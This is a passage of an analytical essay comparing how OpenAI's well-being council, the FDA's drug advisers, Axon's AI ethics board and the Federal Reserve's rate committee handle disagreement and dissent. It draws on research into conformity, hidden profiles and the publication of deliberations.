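OpenAI planned for adult mode to produce erotic text but not erotic images, voice or video, and a spokeswoman compared the result to smut rather than pornography. The company said it trained its models not to encourage exclusive relationships and to remind users that they need people in the real world. It had hired mental health experts and planned to monitor the feature's long-term effects, good and bad.

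Some employees also opposed a ban on erotica on principle, because they thought it followed the same reasoning that people had once used to suppress other taboo subjects, including LGBT content. Adults can buy erotic novels without a psychologist's approval, and it isn't obvious why a company should hold a chatbot to a stricter standard. Unlike a novel, a chatbot can reply to its user and remember their name. Nobody had measured how much that difference matters, as OpenAI conceded when it promised research.

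The company also had a commercial interest, since Altman had suggested that explicit content would increase growth and revenue. That interest doesn't make the argument from adult freedom wrong, but it is a reason to want advice from people who would not share in the revenue. OpenAI had arranged to get such advice from its well-being council.

### Was there a vote?

The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* opens by saying that the council "reportedly voted unanimously" against adult mode, but a few lines later says only that the members unanimously pushed back. Its source is the *Journal*, whose account of the meeting describes the members as unanimous but does not mention a vote. The Decoder probably introduced the vote by mistake when paraphrasing.

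In a vote, everyone has to take a position on the same question. But if three people speak in a heated meeting, two nod, and one thinks the others are exaggerating without saying so, someone who was there could honestly describe the group as unanimous.

Nearly everything public about the January meeting comes from the *Journal*'s unnamed sources, and articles that repeat the story don't independently confirm it. The sources may have been council members, employees or both, and since they leaked a story that made the launch look reckless, they presumably wanted to stop it. Parts of the account have better support. The *Journal* saw internal documents in which OpenAI staff listed compulsive use, emotional overreliance and a drift towards more extreme content among the feature's risks. In its published replies, the company defended the plan and did not dispute that the council had objected.

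No member appears to have confirmed the account under their own name or publicly resigned over adult mode. Outside advisers to the police-equipment company Axon did publicly resign over a product in 2022.

### What eight people agreeing can show

Suppose OpenAI had picked eight experts on technology and mental health at random and asked each one separately about adult mode. If such experts were evenly divided, the chance that all eight would object would be 1 in 256. If 80% of them opposed the feature, the chance would be about 17%, and if 92% did, about 50%. On these assumptions, unanimity is strong evidence that experts weren't closely divided.

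But OpenAI did not pick the members at random, and they discussed the plan together instead of answering separately. Experiments on conformity show that people in groups sometimes suppress their doubts. Some of the unanimity may also have reflected a shared grievance that OpenAI had asked for their advice and then disregarded it.

The council members' backgrounds also overlapped. Most of the eight study how technology affects mental health or child development, and people with that training look first for harm to vulnerable users. That is a good reason to consult them, but it also means that their eight objections may be closer to two or three independent ones. The council had no specialist in adult sexuality or free expression, who might have accepted the same facts and still thought that adults should choose for themselves. Whether a risk to some users justifies restricting all of them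 is only partly a clinical question.

However, OpenAI chose the council's members, and a company has little reason to appoint its enemies, so selection probably made the council less likely to oppose its plans. The council's opposition therefore counts for more than the same opposition from a campaign group. Ross had worked with OpenAI before, and De Choudhury was open to the idea that AI companions could help people. Przybylski is well known for finding that screen time has only a weak association with teenagers' well-being, so his opposition would be especially significant if he was still a member in January and attended the meeting.

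The council also had stronger evidence for its objection about minors than for the one about emotional dependence. A 12% failure rate is enough to persuade almost anyone, whatever their training, that minors would get in, so the members' unanimity on that point mostly reflects the evidence. On emotional dependence they had individual tragedies, lawsuits and professional judgement, but no long-term study of erotic chatbots, so their agreement may come more from their shared training.

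### Aducanumab: the same conflict in public

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, also takes advice from outside experts and is free to reject it. Its best-known recent conflict with them was over aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, which removes a protein called amyloid that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because an early analysis predicted they would fail. With more data, one trial seemed to show that a high dose slightly slowed patients' decline, but the other, which had a nearly identical design, did not.

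On 6 November 2020, the FDA presented the evidence to its advisory committee on neurological drugs. The committee voted on four questions, simplified here.

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the favourable trial, taken alone, strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier, smaller trial support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
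| Taking everything together, is it reasonable to treat the favourable trial as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

FDA committee members vote at the same time, so that nobody can follow a colleague's lead, and then explain their votes one by one for the transcript. The FDA also published the briefing papers for the meeting, which showed a split inside the agency. Its clinical reviewers found the evidence persuasive, but its statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, explained at length why he disagreed.

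The FDA approved the drug on 7 June 2021 through accelerated approval, which allows it to accept an effect on a biological marker, in this case amyloid, if that effect is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. The agency's reasoning had some support in the third vote, where nobody answered no. But the committee had not voted on whether removing amyloid was likely to help patients, and an FDA official had told the November meeting that the agency wasn't using amyloid in that way.

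Three members resigned within days: the neurologists Joel Perlmutter and David Knopman, and Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School. Knopman had not taken part in the November meeting, because he had worked on one of the trials. Kesselheim published his resignation letter, which called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history" and complained that the agency had changed its grounds for approval at the last minute. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

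Because the FDA's advisory committees vote in public, researchers can count how often the agency departs from their advice. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions, 2008–2015* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared committee votes at 376 meetings with the agency's subsequent actions. The FDA disagreed with its advisers in 22% of cases. It was stricter than they were in three quarters of those, and so more lenient after about one meeting in eighteen.

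The aducanumab decision looks very rare by that measure because most committees vote in favour, which leaves the FDA few negative votes to overrule. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs, 2010–2021* (Daval et al., 2023) separates the two kinds of vote. The FDA approved 97% of the drugs its committees favoured and declined to approve 67% of those they opposed, so about a third of negative votes on new drugs did not prevent approval. Kesselheim, who had resigned over one such approval, was a co-author.

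Nobody can make either calculation for OpenAI's council because the number of times it has advised the company is not public. OpenAI itself described taking the experts' advice on parental controls, but the case in which it rejected their advice became public through unnamed sources.

The FDA is this open because the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires committees that advise the US government to meet in public and keep minutes. The act doesn't apply to a panel that a company assembles for its own use. A public session on adult mode would also have revealed to teenagers how often the age check failed, but OpenAI could have withheld that figure and still published a sentence saying that its advisers opposed the launch and explaining why it disagreed.

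Openness did not give the FDA's advisers more power. The agency publicly overruled them, whereas OpenAI has, for now, done what its council wanted. But a reader who doubts Kesselheim can check the trial data, the questions, each member's vote and the agency's reply, and may decide that the FDA was right. The public evidence on the adult mode dispute is limited to a few phrases from unnamed people, one error rate for an unspecified date, and OpenAI's general assurances. The three FDA advisers who left made their objections public, but the two people missing from OpenAI's page could have left in protest, taken new jobs or reached the end of an agreed term.

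## Axon's AI ethics board: a split vote followed by nine resignations

Nine outside advisers on Axon's AI ethics board resigned together in June 2022 and published a letter explaining why. Axon, an Arizona company called Taser until 2017, sells Taser stun weapons, police body cameras, and software, some of it AI-based, for managing the footage. Early that year, its customers included about 17,000 of the roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States, according to *Axon halts Taser drone work* (Dastin and Dave, 2022). The ethics board advised the chief executive, Rick Smith, but like OpenAI's well-being council, it had no power to make decisions.

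### What Axon promised its advisers

When Axon set up its AI ethics board in 2018, most of the people it invited from civil liberties and racial justice groups declined to join. More than 40 such groups signed an open letter urging the board to treat some products, above all live face recognition on body cameras, as unethical in all circumstances. By June 2019 the board had eleven members from fields including law, computer science and policing. The board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes their terms of service.

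The board's operating principles were six commitments from Axon. The company would let the board discuss any new AI or police technology with substantial ethical risks while Axon was still considering it, and again before launching a product that raised ethical concerns. The company would also explain how its algorithms worked, what data it had trained them on and how people might misuse them.

The principles had no rules for disagreements within the board, such as a voting rule or a provision for minority reports, and didn't require Axon to answer the board's advice. These gaps mattered little at first, because the members often reached consensus and the 2019 report contained only what all of them accepted. A lone objector could presumably keep a passage out of a report this way, but had no guaranteed place to publish the objection.

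The members were free to publish partly because Axon had promised, when it launched the board, one or two public reports a year on the board's work. The members also signed non-disclosure agreements, which had put off some of the people who declined to join. The agreements covered products in development, but members could discuss a product once Axon made it public, and they didn't need permission to talk to journalists. If Axon dropped a product, they had to keep it secret.

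### Advice that Axon followed

In 2019 the board advised Axon not to develop face matching, which compares a face with a database of known people, for its body cameras or any other product. The software made too many errors under real conditions, with a moving camera and uncertain light, and it made more errors with women, young people and people of colour. Axon agreed not to proceed, given the state of the technology, according to *Axon AI ethics Board* by the Policing Project, the centre at New York University's law school that staffed the board.

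This advice was easy for Axon to follow. The company had told the board that none of its staff were working on a face-matching product, so it gave up only the option of developing one. Its promise was also conditional. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that check faces against a watch list. The board had planned to revisit the question as the technology improved, but it no longer existed by then.

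Licence plate readers were a harder test because Axon had already announced a product. The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work* reported that, after a series of meetings, Axon agreed to adopt nearly all of the board's recommendations for Fleet 3, a police car camera system that reads plates automatically.

### The vote on a limited trial

In 2021 Axon told the board about ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the board's response. The nine members who resigned wrote the report with the Policing Project.

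Several members considered some uses, such as crowd control at protests, unacceptable from the start. The board concentrated on the case it found most persuasive, that of an officer facing an armed person. A Taser has a range of about 25 feet, so the officer often uses a gun instead. A drone could bring the Taser close while the officer stayed back. The members designed a trial for that case. A human would decide on every shot, a supervisor would have to unlock the weapon, and police would need authorisation from lawmakers. The members then voted on whether Axon should run the trial if it adopted every safeguard.

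Eight members voted against the trial and four voted for it. The four thought the safeguards justified trying the drones in a few cities, given that American police shoot and kill over a thousand people a year. The eight agreed that the drones might save lives but doubted police would follow the safeguards. Departments often fail to enforce their own rules, the law makes it hard to sue officers who break them, and officers dismissed by one department often find work at another. The trial's designers had an ideal department in mind, but a successful trial could lead to sales to many less careful ones.

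Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the meeting, called it "easily our most fraught ever" in The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*. Each member said how they felt before the vote, so they knew which way their colleagues leaned, but four still voted with the minority. The FDA's advisers, by contrast, vote simultaneously.

### From Uvalde to the resignations

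On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to station in schools and other public places. Remote operators would use camera networks to find an attacker. The board hadn't yet explained its vote to the company and had never evaluated drones in schools.

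Members had learned of the plan only that week. Friedman "begged Rick not to go public" without consulting the board, he told The Markup in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). When that failed, the board, which had split over a limited police trial, agreed on a unanimous statement against the school announcement, calling Axon's decision "deeply regrettable". Axon tweeted the statement shortly after its announcement, according to Associated Press reporting in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

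Axon's shares rose nearly 6% on the news. On Friday Smith defended the idea on Reddit and told the Associated Press that he hoped the members wouldn't resign. By Sunday, Wael Abd-Almageed, an engineer on the board, had told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were leaving, and Axon announced that day that it was pausing the project. Smith already knew about the resignations, because his statement on Sunday called them unfortunate. The members' letter is dated Monday 6 June, and some coverage puts the pause on Monday too, which makes it look like a reply to the letter.

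In their letter, *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022), the nine accepted that they were only advisers and that Axon had rejected their advice before. This time, they wrote, Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them and proposed the kind of constant surveillance they had warned against for years. They also thought the company was exploiting the recent shootings, and said they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner".

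### Smith's defence and the members who stayed

In Axon's press release, quoted in Fortune (2022), Smith argued that the only viable response to a mass shooter at present was another person with a gun. He told the Associated Press that he had not ignored the board, that people could disagree, and that the public dispute proved the board was "not a whitewash". He also wanted to raise the idea while the public was still thinking about Uvalde, because in six months people would "focus a lot more on what could go wrong". An ethics board's job is to focus on what could go wrong, so this is a strange argument against waiting for one.

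Smith's stronger argument was that Axon had launched nothing. The operating principles required a discussion before a launch, and a product that was still years away arguably didn't trigger that rule. But Axon had also promised in those principles to let the board weigh a risky technology while the company was considering it. Smith could reply that the board had spent a year on Taser drones, and Friedman and colleagues concede that school shootings had come up briefly, but the board gave the police trial far more scrutiny.

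WIRED's *Axon’s Taser-Drone Plans Prompt AI Ethics Board Resignations* names three members who didn't sign the letter: Carmen Best and Charlie Beck, former police chiefs of Seattle and Los Angeles, and Warren Stanley, a former head of the California Highway Patrol. None of them appears to have explained the decision publicly. WIRED counted four non-signers, which would fit the board of 13 reported in Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). However, the vote adds up to 12, and the nine later said the board had 12 members, so three probably stayed.

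The members who resigned included a supporter of the police trial, the community organiser Mecole Jordan-McBride. She resigned over the school plan, which she told The Record seemed "fanciful". The board never published how each member voted, but if all eight opponents of the trial also resigned, the three who stayed had all voted for it. That would fit with their backgrounds, and Friedman recalled police members describing shootings that such a weapon might have prevented.

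### Why outsiders could see the disagreement

On Friday the Associated Press could report only that some members had expressed reservations about police drones. Abd-Almageed then gave Reuters the vote count, eight to four, which showed that the opposition was more than a few individual worries. The later report included the reasons on both sides, but it combined the members' views instead of attributing them and gave the minority one paragraph.

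By announcing the drones, Smith freed the members to talk about them despite their non-disclosure agreements, and in 2023 Friedman and colleagues used only product details that Axon had already made public. If Axon had kept working on ION quietly, the members would have had to rely on the company's agreement to let them publish a full report on their decision, which WIRED reported was due in the autumn and which Axon could have delayed.

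The members were also freer to speak because none of them risked a livelihood by leaving, whereas a member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group might. On the terms described in 2019, Axon paid each of them $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, and they had careers elsewhere, mostly in universities and campaign groups. One of the nine, Miles Brundage, worked on policy at OpenAI. They were less independent of one another, since Friedman directed the Policing Project, which employed Jordan-McBride and had received $20,000 from Axon towards its work for the board.

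Resigning together made the members' protest harder to dismiss than a single resignation, which a company can attribute to a personal quarrel or a busy schedule. Axon lost three quarters of its board at once, and the board soon disbanded.

A public dispute over an advisory body can be about its membership rather than its advice. Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, an eight-member panel on the ethics of AI, on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it on 4 April. Thousands of employees had signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, had already withdrawn. The council never met, so the dispute gives no evidence of how Google would have treated an objection to one of its products.

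### Did resigning give the advisers power?

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining can leave. On that view, resignation is an adviser's main source of power, because an adviser can't block a decision but can withdraw the credibility a board gives the company. Events at Axon seem to support this. Smith pressed ahead despite the vote, the members' private pleas and their unanimous statement, and paused only when most of the board was leaving.

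But the resignations coincided with a wider outcry. The EFF, a digital rights group whose surveillance litigation director was among the nine, had urged people to challenge Smith on Reddit. Axon attributed the pause to "feedback" in general, and the resignations may have been only part of that feedback.

The pause didn't last long. In January 2023 Smith announced partnerships with drone companies at an Axon conference, though the company told The Record that Taser drones in schools were still an idea rather than a product. That April, Axon said it wanted to explore weapons on robots over the longer term, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, according to The Markup. A shareholder proposal to end the Taser drone project won only 13.67% of the vote, according to PRI, a network of investors. Axon had no Taser drone for sale as of September 2023, but that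 isn't strong evidence that the resignations worked, since Smith had said from the start that any launch was a long way off.

The clearest harm was the loss of the board. In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which is led by an Axon executive vice president and advises on "a limited number of products per year". A year later, The Markup found no reports from the new council and no copy of its operating principles on Axon's website, and the company didn't directly answer whether the council was advising on armed drones. Axon also appeared to have removed the old board's reports from its site, though the Policing Project still hosts copies.

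The nine had therefore given up their early access to Axon's plans, which they valued highly, and their successors worked under terms that made public disagreement less likely. The loss of early access is hard to measure because it concerns products that outsiders may never hear about. But if the nine had stayed, Axon could have kept citing a respected board while announcing plans the board hadn't examined, and board members had already been criticized for working with the company at all.

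Advisers can use a credible threat to resign to influence many decisions, whereas a mass resignation usually influences only one. The nine went ahead with their resignations after Axon had paused the project, when they might instead have demanded stronger rules as a condition of staying. They may have been right that Smith would have broken those rules too. Still, an adviser who wants to keep some influence after leaving would do better to settle the terms for any successor body before resigning, including its right to publish.

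Two of the nine members who resigned wanted stronger checks on companies than resignation. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop" to company ethics. Abd-Almageed told WIRED that a company shouldn't develop a product its ethics board considers problematic. A binding vote would have ended the dispute in May 2022, but it would also have stopped the limited police trial, which four of the twelve members thought could save lives.

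## Why committees show a united front: experiments and the Federal Reserve's transcripts

Outsiders learned that Axon's ethics board had split eight to four only because a departing member told a reporter. When a committee says it agrees, as OpenAI's well-being council reportedly did in private, it is much harder to know what the agreement means. Suppose a panel of seven safety advisers unanimously recommends releasing a model. All seven may have read the same test results and reached the same conclusion. Some may have had doubts but dropped them, or kept quiet, because everybody else seemed sure. Or they may have split four to three and agreed to present the recommendation publicly as unanimous.

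Committee members may present a united front because they share evidence, because they conform, or because they hide their disagreement for strategic reasons, and the press release would look the same in each case. Psychologists have studied conformity and how groups share evidence in laboratory experiments, while economists have worked out why experts might conceal a split and looked for signs of this at the US Federal Reserve.

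### Conformity: Asch's lines

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed groups of male college students a line and asked which of three others matched it in length. Only one person in each group was a real subject. The other six to eight were working for Asch, and on some trials they all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the subject answered. Asch's 123 subjects gave a wrong answer in 36.8% of those trials, compared with less than 1% for people judging alone. About a quarter of the subjects never followed the group.

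Asch then gave the subject an ally, a helper who answered correctly. Subjects with an ally made only about a quarter as many errors as those facing a unanimous group, he reported in *Scientific American* in 1955. Errors also fell, to 9%, when one helper broke with the majority by choosing a line that was further from the truth than the majority's choice. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who has long studied dissent, argues in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that one challenger, even a mistaken one, frees other people to disagree. An adviser with a weak argument against a release may therefore make it easier for a colleague with a strong one to speak. Allies may also help to explain why four members of Axon's board voted for the police trial after hearing that most of their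 colleagues opposed it.

Asch's result has held up well. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern. Each subject sat with five helpers and judged ten sets of lines. The helpers gave the wrong answer on six sets, and the subjects followed them 33% of the time. When the experimenters paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer, the error rate fell to 25%. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in a database of replications, also lists a successful repeat in Bosnia and Herzegovina, with a rate of 35.4%.

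Franzen and Mader also asked their subjects about politics. When the helpers said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of subjects agreed, but when the helpers said the opposite, only 29% did. Across five such questions the average gap was 38 percentage points. The subjects were students among strangers, and many had probably not thought much about the questions. Experts who have spent a month on a safety report may be harder to persuade, but they also have to keep working with the people they disagree with.

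Unlike in Asch's task, the right answer in a safety judgement isn't obvious. If six competent colleagues think a safeguard is adequate, a seventh who doubts it has good reason to reconsider, and changing one's mind for that reason isn't cowardice. Higher stakes may not reduce conformity. Franzen and Mader describe an earlier experiment in which 90 people tried to identify figures they had seen. Offering a prize for accuracy roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. The sample was small, and other studies of payment conflict with one another, but the pattern makes sense because people who badly want to be right and can't tell what the right answer is will rely on others.

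### Evidence that only one member has

Committee members can honestly agree and still be wrong if one of them doesn't share a crucial piece of evidence. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, in which each member's own information favours one option but their combined information favours another.

Suppose a clinician, a security engineer and a lawyer are advising on whether to launch a chatbot now or wait. All three know that it passed the standard safety tests and that the previous version drew few complaints. Each also knows something the others don't. The clinician has seen the chatbot encourage a patient with an eating disorder, the engineer has found a way around its filters, and the lawyer has learned that it gives children's data to advertisers. If all five facts matter equally, each adviser has two reasons to launch and one to wait, so all three favour launching. Together, however,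 they have two reasons to launch and three to wait. If they begin the meeting by giving their verdicts, they will find that they agree and may well end the discussion before sharing their reasons to wait.

In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind, covering more than 3,000 groups. Groups talked far more about facts everyone already knew than about facts only one member had. They were eight times less likely to find the best option when the facts were divided among the members than when everyone had all of them. *Quality of group decisions by board members*, the same kind of experiment with people who sit on boards, attributes such failures to confirmation bias: groups tend to stick with whatever most members preferred before the discussion.

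Disagreement at the start helps groups make better decisions. In an experiment with 135 groups of three who were choosing among job candidates, groups that began by agreeing on the wrong person almost never found the right one. Groups that began divided found the right one more often, even when no member had initially preferred that candidate. Disagreement gave members a reason to keep talking, which brought out the missing facts.

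This complicates the usual remedy for conformity, which is to have people commit to an opinion before they hear anyone else's. If the three members voted simultaneously, as the FDA's advisers do, they could all vote to launch the chatbot and the clinician's patient would still go unmentioned. Members would have to write down their evidence as well as their votes.

### Real dissenters and assigned ones

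A chief executive who worries about too much agreement can easily ask somebody to play devil's advocate and argue against the group, whatever they personally believe. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested whether this works as well as sincere dissent. In this kind of experiment, one person argues against the rest of the group. Some groups believe that the person is sincere, while others know that the person is playing a part.

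Real dissent worked better than a devil's advocate. According to Nemeth's account in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), people who faced a real dissenter had more thoughts of their own about the issue and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the position they already held. The second group may have felt that they had already considered the other side and could stop worrying about it.

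Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found something similar with 201 employees and managers, a more relevant group than students. They formed groups of three, some whose members all preferred the same option and some whose members disagreed, and had some of the groups use a devil's advocate. Groups usually look for information that supports what they already favour, and real disagreement did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did.

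Still, in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that used a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that simply talked, but they also had more personal friction. An assigned critic can be better than no critic and still be worse than a sincere one, so a company should benefit more from appointing advisers who already disagree than from appointing seven who agree and telling one of them to object.

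### Why two experts would hide a split

Conformity and unshared facts can mislead the committee members themselves. In strategic concealment, the members know they disagree but hide it from everyone else. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2005; final version 2007) explains why even honest experts who want the best decision would do this.

In the simplest version of their model, two people must decide whether to go ahead with a project, and each forms a private view of it. An expert's view is always right, while a non-expert's is right half the time, and the members don't know which kind they are. They want to make a good decision, but they also want to look competent to outsiders. Two experts would always form the same view, so if the members disagree, at least one of them isn't an expert.

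Suppose each member has a 50% chance of being an expert, and imagine 80 such committees.

| Who is an expert | Committees | Members agree | Members disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Only the first member | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second member | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Neither | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 50 | 30 |

An outsider who sees the two members agree knows their committee is one of the 50 in the third column. The first member is an expert on 30 of those, or 60%, but on only 10 of the 30 committees where the two disagree, or 33%. The same is true of the second member. Both therefore look better if they hide a disagreement, even the one who was right, because outsiders can't yet tell which one that was.

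In general, if each member has a chance *p* of being an expert, agreement changes an outsider's estimate of that chance to *p*(1 + *p*)/(1 + *p*²), and disagreement changes it to *p*/(1 + *p*). The eminent advisers a company most wants to be associated with therefore have the most to lose from a public argument. For two advisers with *p* at 90%, agreeing raises the estimate only to 94%, but disagreeing cuts it to 47%.

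These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that experts are never wrong. If experts are right 80% of the time, the 60% and 33% in the first example become 54% and 45%. Nobody can always predict correctly what a new AI model will do, and outsiders who understand this should think only slightly less of advisers who disagree. This weakens the incentive to hide a split but doesn't remove it.

The desire to look competent can also distort the decision. Suppose the two members should approve a risky project only if both think it is good. Outsiders who see an approval will infer that the members agreed, and put each member's chance of being an expert at 60%. A rejection might mean that they disagreed, so the figure falls to 45%. Members with mixed evidence then have a selfish reason to approve. If they should instead reject a project only if both think it is bad, mixed evidence gives them a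 selfish reason to reject it. A safety body could therefore be biased in either direction, depending on which decision outsiders take as a sign of agreement.

Some committee members gain from open disagreement. Visser and Swank mention an academic on an advisory committee who wants to be known as an independent thinker, and a member who has to show the group they represent how they voted.

### The tapes at the Federal Reserve

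The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States, consists of the Federal Reserve's seven governors, including the chair, and the presidents of its twelve regional banks. All nineteen join the discussion, but only twelve vote at a time. Members rarely vote against the chair. Visser and Swank cite a count in which dissents made up 8% of votes between 1966 and 1996, and they quote a former vice-chairman who thought members should argue in meetings "but close ranks in public". The economist Gorodnichenko, who has studied the historical transcripts, writes that the committee's statements typically sound unanimous while its internal debates rarely are.

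Those transcripts exist by accident. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over them but kept a typed copy of each discussion in the archives. Most members learned about the copies in October 1993, while Henry Gonzalez, a congressman angry about the Fed's secrecy, was pressing it to open up. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay and later extended this policy to new ones.

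Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chair, had warned Congress against publishing transcripts of its meetings. He said members needed to be able to try out half-formed ideas, and if they knew the public would read them, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". This is the standard argument for keeping advisers' deliberations private, and the Fed had inadvertently set up a test of it. Most members believed that no word-for-word record survived until November 1993, when they learned that anyone would be able to read what they said after five years. They hadn't chosen the change, and few had expected it.

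### Did members dissent less?

The formal votes contain too few dissents to answer this, so *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) uses what members said in meetings. Ellen Meade had read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and noted whether each speaker accepted Greenspan's proposal or wanted a higher or lower interest rate, however that person voted later. Her notes showed much more disagreement than the voting record. The paper found that members became less willing to voice dissent after the change. An earlier version under the same title (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) reports the effect both for interest rates and for the committee's "bias", its signal about where rates might go next.

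Greenspan seems to have been right, then, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The economy changed during those years, and so did the committee, as the Clinton administration appointed more academic economists. If members had less to argue about in 1996 than in 1991, dissent would have fallen even without the transcripts.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, dealt with this by comparing newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. A change in the economy affects everyone, but newcomers have less established reputations and should react more strongly to being on the record. The study followed the 19 members who were serving when the news broke, from four years before it to four years after. It counted each member's words, statements, questions and numbers, and used software that sorts vocabulary into topics to see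 what each person talked about. The researchers used Meade's notes to work out which topics went with dissent, then used those topics to estimate how likely each member was to be dissenting at each meeting.

They also separated two parts of the meeting. Members first describe the state of the economy, mostly from prepared remarks. Then the chair proposes an interest rate and the others respond, so they can rely less on prepared remarks.

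On average, members gave longer and more scripted speeches once they knew about the transcripts. In the discussion of interest rates, they used 30% more words but made 16% fewer separate statements, asked 29% fewer questions and cited 45% more numbers. Part of the fall in statements may be an artefact, because the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have cut small interjections. The estimated level of dissent did not change significantly, which fits poorly with Meade and Stasavage's result.

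The differences between newcomers and veterans are more informative. The table shows the change among newcomers relative to colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before November 1993.

| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | no clear difference | −34% |
| Questions asked | no clear difference | −52% |
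| Estimated chance of not dissenting | not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers came better prepared than before, citing more data and covering a wider range of topics when they described the economy. After Greenspan made his proposal, however, they asked fewer questions, kept to a narrower range of topics and were less likely to disagree with him.

The evidence on dissent is weaker than the evidence on scripting. The 3.5% effect is small, and it lost statistical significance when Hansen and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into 70 topics instead of 40. When they applied their method to Meade and Stasavage's coding of dissent, the result was in the same direction but wasn't significant either. Publishing the transcripts clearly made the debate more scripted and probably made some members less willing to object.

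### Better prepared and more cautious

The same people would work harder and speak up less because both protect a reputation. Someone reading the transcript five years later can see who had studied the figures, so members have a reason to prepare. The reader can also see who stood alone against the chair and turned out to be wrong, and a newcomer can avoid that risk by agreeing. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, said that a young president with a career to build and a family to feed "tends to be more moderate in his opposition to governors". He was describing the committee before anyone expected the transcripts to be published, so publication would have added to an existing pressure.

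Hansen and colleagues tried to work out whether the gain from preparation was larger than the loss from conformity by measuring influence. If a member says something informative, colleagues should take up the same topics later. By this measure, newcomers gained influence after 1993. Their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the following meeting rose by between 2% and 12% relative to veterans, depending on the measure of similarity. They conclude that the gain was at least as large as the loss.

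That is the best available evidence that publicity can help a committee on balance, but a member who gets the chair to talk about a topic isn't necessarily right about it. The paper acknowledges that the finding alone does not mean US monetary policy improved.

The transcripts could also mislead if members had moved their real arguments elsewhere. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, argue that experts who have to publish their meetings will settle their differences in private pre-meetings. The official record would then contain less dissent even if members disagreed as much as ever. Something similar happened at the Fed. Laurence Meyer, a governor in the late 1990s, recalled that Greenspan would visit each governor's office in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues answer that their results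 became stronger when they looked only at the regional presidents, who worked in other cities and had less access to Greenspan. Pre-meetings are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although the presidents could still have conferred by telephone.

Hansen and colleagues recommend publishing the prepared part of a meeting and keeping the free discussion private. The Bank of England's rate-setters had already settled into a routine that fits this recommendation: they debated freely on the first day and gave prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first day.

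### What carries over to AI companies

Nobody appears to have run a comparable test on an AI company's safety advisers, so any lesson for them is an extrapolation. The Fed's committee is a closer match than its formal votes suggest, however. Hansen and colleagues describe it under Greenspan as "rather like an advisory committee", since the others could argue with him but almost never got a policy he opposed. Other chairs had similar influence. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues studied transcripts from 1966 to 1990 in *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (2025). A summary of that research, UT Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), reports that the chair's preferred change in rates passed almost one-for-one into the decision, while other members' preferences had little effect. Arguments could still matter later. Meyer said he listened closely to his colleagues because "it could change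 my mind, even if it could not change my vote".

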